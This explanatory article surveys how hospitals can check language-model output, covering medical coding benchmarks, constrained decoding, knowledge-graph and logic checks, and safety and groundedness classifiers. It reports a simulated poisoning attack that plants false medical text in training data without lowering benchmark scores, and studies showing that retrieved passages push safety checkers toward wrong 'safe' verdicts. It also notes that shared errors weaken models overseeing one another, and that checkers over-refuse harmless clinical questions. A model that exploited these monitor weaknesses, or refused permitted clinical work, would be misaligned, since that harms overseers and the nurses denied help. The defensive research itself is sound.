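Medical coding is a good test of linking because every diagnosis has an official entry. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code. They used over 27,000 codes from the records of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. GPT-4 did best, with exact matches for 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes, 45.9% of codes from the older ICD-9-CM and 49.8% of CPT codes. Llama 2 70B got less than 3% right in each coding system.

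GPT-4 did much better on common codes. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted by how often the hospital used them, it got 75.5% exactly right. Soroush and colleagues think common codes also appear more often in training text. They blame tokenisation for errors too, because it splits a code into pieces that don't match the levels of the classification.

The task was artificial, as Mount Sinai itself cautions, and models could do worse on real notes. But Soroush and colleagues also gave the models no search tools or further training, and both help. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's F1 score from 0.182 to 0.726 on the 50 commonest codes in a set of hospital records. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's codes that are right, with recall, the share of the right codes that it found:

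F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a similar gain for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score for exact ICD-10 codes rose from 0.180 to 0.704. The test used synthetic notes, and real ones are probably messier.

Newer general models also do better than older ones, even without special training. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian, and the model chose the right category for 81.0% of them. It had to get only the first three characters of each ICD-10 code right, so this result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33.9%.

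Whole hospital notes are much harder, since the model must also decide which conditions to code. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 150 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The table gives F1 scores. Rare codes occurred at most 100 times in a set of training records, and common ones more than 1,000 times.

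| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on these records | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 from memory | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with lookup tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a fixed sequence of steps | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |

Looking codes up nearly doubled Claude's score on rare codes, where its memory was weakest. The fixed sequence did even better, but it nearly always failed on injuries. In a second test it scored 0.01 to 0.03 on them, while Claude scored 0.28 to 0.36 when it could use the tools more freely. A patient who breaks a hip at home needs one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place, and the fixed sequence rarely found the last two. The human coders' answers also contain errors, including codes for conditions that aren't in the notes, so even a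 perfect system would score below 1.

### Restricting output to valid entries

A model that writes codes as ordinary text can produce one that doesn't exist. Constrained decoding prevents this. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

P′(token) = P(token) / total probability of the permitted tokens

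Suppose an order form accepts only 10, 20 or 40 milligrams of a drug, and each dose is a single token. The model gives "400" a probability of 60%, "40" 30% and "20" 10%. Software prevents a dangerous error by removing "400", then divides the other two probabilities by 0.4, so "40" now has 75% and "20" has 25%.

But the rescaling can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the model had given 98% of its probability to forbidden answers, 1.5% to "40" and 0.5% to "20", the result would again be 75% and 25%. The nurse would see a normal-looking dose, although the model had almost no basis for it. The permitted answers should include "none of these" so that the model can abstain.

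Restricting a model's output can also improve safety. A model that can produce only a code from a list can't explain how to poison somebody, whatever the request. But it also can't answer a nurse's question about an overdose, so the method suits filling in forms better than conversation.

For accuracy, the main limitation is that a valid code can still be the wrong one. In Soroush and colleagues' test, 81.5% of GPT-4's incorrect ICD-10-CM codes were real codes for something else, so a rule that accepts every real code would not have excluded them. Yock and colleagues' software rejected any code that the model had not first found with a search tool, but only 56% of the codes Claude submitted were right. Depending on the model, 74% to 95% of the wrong codes were ones it had looked up and checked against the official list before submitting them.

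A shorter list of candidates removes more wrong answers but may also remove the right one. Kopanichuk and colleagues trained a small model to pick ten candidate codes for each diagnosis, and its list included the right code 93.05% of the time. A large Qwen model then chose the right code from the list for 80.41% of all diagnoses, or about 86% of those where the list included it. Improving the Qwen model alone could not raise accuracy above 93.05%. Their final system used the Qwen model for only 32% of diagnoses and reached 83.2% accuracy. It coded 33 more diagnoses correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol, at a lower computing cost.

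Another approach is to have the model describe the diagnosis in words and let software find the code. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) tested a model that could put unlimited questions to a program that held the correct diagnoses. Even so, its F1 score on one set of notes was only 0.44, partly because it wrote codes that were close but wrong, such as M54.50 instead of M54.5. A system that looked up descriptions in an index avoided these errors and scored higher. American coders now use M54.50 for unspecified low back pain, so the right code can depend on the edition. Software can also check a model's choice against neighbouring codes in the classification, which raised one model's F1 score by up to 0.16 in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025).

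### Checking a dose against an entry

Suppose a model tells a nurse, "Adults with a fever can take up to 6 g of paracetamol a day." Software can check this in four steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** A language model turns the sentence into the triple (paracetamol, maximum daily adult dose, 6 g). It drops the fever, which doesn't affect the limit.
2. **Link the names.** Software matches "paracetamol" to the record for acetaminophen, and "can take up to" to the record's field for the maximum dose.
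3. **Look up the relation.** The field contains 4 g.
4. **Decide.** The software converts both doses to the same unit and compares them. Since 6 g is not 4 g, the entry contradicts the claim. If the model had written 4,000 mg, the entry would have supported it. If the record were missing or the field empty, the result would be "absent".

Extraction can lose an important qualification. If the model had written that a patient with liver disease can take up to 4 g, and the software had reduced this to the same kind of triple, the entry would have supported the claim. A triple has no place for the patient's condition, so the knowledge base needs separate entries for such patients. Linking to the wrong record is just as dangerous, because a wrong dose for one drug may be the correct dose for another with a similar name. Support from a record shows only that a claim is grounded, so a claim that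 repeats a misprint in the record would still pass.

### Why "absent" is the hard case

A drug has one maximum dose for a given kind of patient, so any other figure contradicts it. But most relations allow more than one correct answer. A graph may list five conditions that a drug treats, but it seldom lists the thousands that the drug doesn't treat. If the model's output includes the claim that the drug treats migraine and the graph has no such triple, the claim may be false or the graph may be incomplete.

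Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. The graph has entries for 80% of the true claims. It contradicts 20 of the false ones and has nothing on the other 30. If every link works perfectly, the results depend on how the software treats absent claims:

| Absent claims count as | True claims flagged | False claims flagged | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
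| Suspect | 190 | 50 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 20 | 30 |

The strict rule catches every falsehood, but 79% of its warnings are false alarms, so nurses would probably start to ignore them. The lenient rule raises no false alarms but misses most of the falsehoods. The hospital could instead label claims missing from the knowledge base as unverified and send them to a pharmacist, who would have 220 to check. Many of these claims would probably concern new or rare drugs, which a model is most likely to get wrong.

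### How errors multiply

In practice, the links don't all work. Suppose the software extracts a claim correctly 95% of the time, links the drug correctly 95% of the time, matches the relation 90% of the time and compares the values correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole check works is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.80

So the software checks a simple claim properly 80% of the time, although each step fails at most a tenth of the time. For a claim about a drug interaction, the chance falls to 76% because the software has to link a second drug. For an answer with five simple claims, the chance that it checks all of them properly is 32%. If linking were as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol's coding of short diagnoses, about 81%, the chance for a single simple claim would fall from 80% to 68%.

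A failed link often makes a true claim appear to be missing from the knowledge base. This kind of failure doesn't let a falsehood through, but under a strict rule a pharmacist has to spend time checking the claim.

### Screening for planted medical misinformation

A knowledge graph is most useful when the model's own knowledge is corrupt, because the graph doesn't depend on what the model learned. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this case in *Nature Medicine* by simulating an attack, adding false, AI-written medical text to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. The US government's AHRQ PSNet summarises their work in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

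According to NYU Langone, where the research team works, false text making up 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%.

TechSpot reports that the altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks, and that neither prompt engineering nor later instruction tuning repaired them. A benchmark samples a whole field, so it may contain few questions on the topics an attacker chose. A hospital that compared models by their benchmark scores could therefore pick an altered one without noticing.

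The researchers then built a screen for a model's output. It recognises medical terms in an answer and looks up the phrases that contain them in a validated biomedical knowledge graph. According to Hackaday's *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), the screen marks anything it can't verify as potential misinformation, which is the strict rule for absent claims. NYU Langone adds that the screen works with any model, runs almost in real time and needs only consumer-grade hardware. Because the graph's relations are fixed, the same phrase always gets the same result, and a person can see which phrase failed.

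In a test on 1,000 passages, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. With that recall, its F1 score of 0.857 implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. That proportion would probably be higher on a hospital ward, where a much smaller share of the output should be misinformation, because the number of false alarms depends mainly on how many true statements the screen checks.

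Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who led the work, says that the framework "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs". He is assessing his own system in a simulation, however, and Hackaday objects that misinformation can still get past the graph. Still, the screen is the only measure in these accounts that worked against the altered models. To catch wrong doses with it, a hospital would need a graph that records doses as well as relations between drugs and diseases.

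### Correcting an answer from triples

Software can also change an answer instead of flagging it. *Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) describes a method that Microsoft developed for assistants that answer questions about its products. The method extracts triples from both the answer and the retrieved documents. If two parts of a triple match the documents and the third doesn't, software replaces the third. For example, if an answer gave paracetamol's limit as 6 g and the documents gave 4 g, the software would change the answer to 4 g. If the subject doesn't appear in the documents, the software deletes the sentence. The method links names by comparing their vectors, so "M365 Business Basic" matches "Microsoft 365 Business Basic".

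On the company's own product questions, correction raised a small model's groundedness from 3.72 to 5.00, as scored by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method removes whatever the documents don't contain, so a high groundedness score is to be expected. The rise in similarity to the expected answers, from 3.49 to 4.52, is better evidence that the answers improved. Both figures come from a vendor's test of its own method, and the researchers assumed that the documents were trustworthy.

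Zhu and Mandivarapu acknowledge that text from outside the documents isn't always a hallucination. Deleting it does little harm in an answer about software prices, but in a hospital it could remove a true drug warning that the search missed. The nurse would never know that the model had written it.

### Checking answers against rules in formal logic

Some rules are too complicated for a table of triples. Suppose a hospital's policy allows adults up to 4 g of paracetamol a day, but only 3 g if they weigh less than 50 kg. In logic, this becomes

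weight ≥ 50 → dose ≤ 4

weight < 50 → dose ≤ 3

If the model says that a patient who weighs 45 kg can take 4 g, software translates this into weight = 45 and dose = 4. It then passes these formulas and the dosing rules to a solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. These formulas can't all be true, so the software rejects the answer. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes such a system. It extracts rules from policy documents automatically and trains a small model to imitate a larger one at translating sentences into formulas for a solver called Z3.

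When the solver finds a contradiction, the formulas do conflict. But language models write the formulas, and *FOL-Proof* (2026) warns that they often mistranslate ordinary sentences. If the translation of the hospital's policy left out the weight limit, the solver would approve 4 g for the 45 kg patient, and the formula would still look well formed. *FOL-Proof* produces reference translations with a rule-based method and uses Z3 to test whether the model's formulas are equivalent to them. It abstains when it can't complete the comparison or doesn't support a sentence's grammar, so a hospital would still need people to check those rules.

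*interwhen* (2026) does most of the work before the model is in use. A leading language model turns each rule of a written policy into a precise specification, then writes a checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. One such rule, from a shop's policy, is that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the original means of payment. The proof guarantees that the program matches the specification, but not that the specification captures what the shop's managers intended. People can review the specification once, though, instead of reviewing every answer.

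A company that sells such a check could truthfully advertise mathematical certainty, since the solver's step has it. But a hospital needs to know the error rate of the whole chain, from policy and answer to formulas and verdict, measured by someone other than the seller. In these papers, researchers test methods they propose themselves. Outsiders can run their own comparisons on public tests of policy compliance, such as RuleArena and DeonticBench, which *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) lists. A useful baseline would be what that paper calls the dominant approach, which is to put the policy in a language model's context and ask it to judge.

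## Separate models that check inputs and outputs

A hospital can also have another language model judge each message, so that the hospital doesn't have to translate its rules into logic. This checker model can judge the nurse's question before the main model receives it, and the answer before the nurse sees it. If the checker judges either one unsafe, software usually shows a preset refusal.

A preset refusal can be worse than the main model's own reply. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), one score for the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful medical questions fell from 96.2% to 1.3% when a checker screened the questions. The checker blocked them before the model could write a refusal specific to the question. Someone who asks about a lethal dose because they feel suicidal might then get a stock sentence instead of a crisis line number.

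### Checkers trained on labelled examples

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built its checker. The researchers first wrote a taxonomy of six kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm and criminal planning, with guidelines on what counts as each. They took users' opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Experts then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and named the kind of harm. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs.

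The checker's input contains the guidelines, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for any kinds of harm it found. Since the verdict is a single token, the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. A hospital that lowers the score needed for a warning will catch more harm but also block more harmless questions.

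Inan and colleagues wanted the checker to apply whatever guidelines it receives, so in some training examples they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". A hospital can therefore remove a category or describe a new one, with or without a few examples. But the training data included only 89 user messages about suicide or self-harm, which may be a hospital's main concern, compared with 3,915 about criminal planning.

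### Checkers that read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models receive a written policy with each text and reason about it before giving a label. If the hospital changes a rule, it can edit the policy instead of retraining the checker.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger one, with about 120 billion weights, labelled 46.3% of the texts correctly, compared with 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from. These scores look low because a text counted as correct only if the labels for every policy were right. With five policies, a model that labelled each one correctly 86% of the time would score only 47% if its errors were independent.

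OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading models for subjects with fine distinctions, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where speed matters less than good labels with explanations. Few hospitals have thousands of labelled harmful questions, so most would probably find it easier to start with a written policy.

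Checking every message with a reasoning model is slow and expensive. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model should check, and sometimes runs that check in the background, so a nurse could see an answer before the check is finished. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computation in some launches.

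### Scripted conversations

Nvidia's toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, can combine checkers with scripts that control the conversation. Developers write the scripts in a language called Colang. A hospital's script might tell the assistant to refer any question about a patient's legal rights to the legal department. The toolkit processes each message in three steps:

1. A language model gives the message a short label, such as "ask about legal rights". Its prompt includes the most similar messages that the developer has already labelled.
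2. If the label matches a script, software takes the next step from that script. Otherwise, the language model chooses a step.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step.

People can read the script, and once the software has the label, it follows the script exactly. But if the model labels a legal question as a medical one, the script for legal questions never runs. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the result depends closely on the search for similar messages. Rebedea and colleagues found that each label needs at least three examples to work well. They also report that the three steps take about three times as long as a normal reply and cost about three times as much.

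The toolkit has a separate check for answers that use no documents. It asks the model the same question several times and has a language model judge whether the answers agree. Rebedea and colleagues tested this check on 20 questions with false premises. GPT-3.5-turbo handled 65% of them properly by itself and 95% with the check. The check would still miss an error that the model repeats every time.

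### Checking claims against passages

A groundedness checker compares an answer with the passages and looks for unsupported claims, which are still common. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies on Vectara's summarisation test in October 2026.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a method in which software splits the answer into sentences and pairs each sentence with each passage. The checker scores every pair, usually from 0 to 1, and a sentence counts as supported if at least one passage scores above 0.5. The system can then delete an unsupported sentence, have the main model rewrite it, or withhold the answer. If the support for a sentence is spread over two passages, the software has to join them before scoring. Otherwise, it would flag a correct dose of 20 milligrams as unsupported when one passage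 gives a limit of 40 milligrams and another says to halve it.

A single sentence can also contain several facts, and the checker has to verify all of them. The researchers trained a small model to do this on examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact followed only from two sentences together, then wrote new versions without one of those sentences. For example, a document with both the 40-milligram limit and the rule to halve it for patients with weak kidneys supports a dose of 20 milligrams for those patients, but a document missing either one doesn't.

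The usual measure for these checkers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

On ten sets of claims labelled by people, the best MiniCheck model, with 770 million weights, scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Guessing would score 50%. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting sentences into single facts barely changed GPT-4's score, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points, and made checking two to four times as expensive.

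Progress since then has been slow. The benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has grown from ten datasets to eleven. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a model with one billion weights that reasons before giving its verdict scored 78.1%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion weights at 77.6%. The best published model in November 2026, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Its average on the original ten datasets is about 78.4%, less than four points above MiniCheck's.

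### How accurate harm checkers are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave general models and dedicated checkers the same items from seven safety tests, about 200 per test. Roughly half of the items were harmful.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
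| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost everything, so its low miss rate is little evidence that it can identify harm. The dedicated checkers raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more harm of kinds they don't claim to cover. One of the seven tests, for instance, covers whether everyday actions are immoral. Llama Guard 3's miss rate may therefore be lower on the harms in its own taxonomy.

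The same checkers have performed differently in other tests. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 checkers and found that Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they let unsafe content through. In the medical test, however, a small ShieldGemma model blocked over 98% of harmful questions and only 1.3% of harmless clinical ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked about as many harmful questions, but also 6.4% of the harmless ones. Unusual answers can also cause errors. Llama Guard, for example, labelled harmless one-letter replies unsafe. A hospital therefore needs to test a checker on its own nurses' questions.

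A model that checks for harmful content also offers little protection against falsehoods. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma model flagged only about 6% of English prompts for misinformation.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a checker with good test scores can produce mostly false warnings, because safety tests often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items and a hospital's traffic doesn't. Suppose nurses and patients send 10,000 requests, of which 1%, or 100, are harmful. A checker that detects 90% of harmful requests flags 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless requests, that adds 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flagged requests are harmful, or about 15%. In general,

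P(harmful | flagged) = h × d / [h × d + (1 − h) × f]

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, about 2% of the flagged ones would be.

The table applies the formula to measured rates, assuming that 1% of requests are harmful.

| Checker and test | Harmful detected | Harmless flagged | Flagged requests that are harmful |
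|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| NeMo Guardrails, 2023 test prompts | 99% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, Safety-Flag | 65.5% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, medical questions | 98% | 6.4% | 13% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, medical questions | 98% | 1.3% | 43% |

The false-alarm rate matters most here. In the invented example, perfect detection would raise the share of flagged requests that are harmful from 15% to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. These rates all come from test questions and could be worse in live use, where staff on an overdose ward may send many harmless requests that look harmful.

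A flagged request in the first example is still about 15 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. That justifies checking the request again, but it is a weak reason to refuse a nurse. OpenAI takes a similar approach when it uses fast classifiers to choose what a slower checker reads.

Groundedness checkers have a milder version of the same problem, because unsupported claims are more common than harmful requests. Two of the commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims in a hospital's answers were unsupported, such a model would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 99 supported claims. About 60% of its warnings would be false, and it would miss 33 unsupported claims.

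### Finance and science

Checkers often do much worse in specialist fields than on general tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) compared the F1 scores that developers reported on their own tests with the checkers' scores for one category of financial risk. Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.94 to 0.34, ShieldGemma from 0.83 to 0.55, and Nvidia's Aegis from 0.76 to 0.58. F1 depends on how many harmful items a test contains, so these drops are only approximate. But almost every checker missed requests for partial financial advice, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a stock fund). Adding descriptions of the missing categories to the prompts didn't solve the problem.

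A newer checker can do worse than an older one in a field like finance. On one financial policy in *Poly-Guard* (2025), the first Llama Guard had an average F1 of 0.287, Llama Guard 2 had 0.658, and the small version of Llama Guard 3 had 0.456. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had 0.684.

Groundedness checkers show a similar weakness in science. According to *ThinknCheck*, a version of MiniCheck with seven billion weights scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact but only 50.0%, no better than guessing, on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. ThinknCheck's own model scored 64.7% on SciFact. Checkers have hardly improved on ExpertQA, a part of LLM-AggreFact with questions written by specialists. MiniCheck scored 59.0% on it in 2024, and the six highest-ranked published models of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%.

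### Retrieved documents and verdicts

A checker may change its verdict when it is given the retrieved passages as well as the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI models instructed to act as checkers. The checkers judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages on the subject.

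The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of these changes were from right to wrong, so its error rate rose by roughly 19 percentage points. When the checkers judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. The researchers labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

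The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe". They changed about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 harmless questions, many of which looked harmful, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. An encyclopaedia article on poisons may therefore help both a nurse and a poisoner get an answer about an overdose. Even one passage had a considerable effect, and so did passages on random subjects.

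Two simple remedies helped little. More reasoning reduced the changes in verdicts by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 points for answers in the one model that She and colleagues could test. Telling the checkers to ignore the documents often reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five checkers, a larger share of the changes in verdicts on questions was harmful. A hospital could avoid the problem by giving its harm checker only the question and the answer. Its groundedness checker still needs the passages, so the two checks should run separately.

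### Whether checkers share the main model's errors

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate reviews the 585 flagged requests from the earlier example. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it confirms 81 harmful requests and about 25 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the remaining warnings are correct. If it makes exactly the same errors, it confirms all 585 requests, and the warnings are no more accurate than before.

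Language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that models may become worse at catching each other's mistakes as they improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking, but the result shows that choosing models from three companies doesn't ensure independent errors.

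*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied a task closer to a checker's. It compared ordinary language models with models built to return a probability for each possible verdict. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, even when they reasoned at length. Some of these may not be real errors, though, because the human markers sometimes disagreed.

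Hobbs and Hinson's system combines three models from different companies and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. It beat two of the models by about two points. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it beat the third by only 0.4 points, a difference that could be chance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can beat one large judge, but adds that a panel can't by itself rank answers correctly when all its members make the same error. It also cites evidence that judges favour text from related models, even when people rate the alternatives equally good.

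For a hospital, the riskiest arrangement is probably a checker that is built from the same model as the assistant and works from memory. If both learned the same wrong dose in pre-training, the checker will approve it. A groundedness checker depends less on memory because it reads the formulary, but it may misread a sentence the same way the assistant does. Screening against a knowledge graph depends even less on what either model learned. Published miss rates are usually measured on other models' errors, so the hospital's pharmacists should collect wrong answers from its own assistant and count how many the checker approves.
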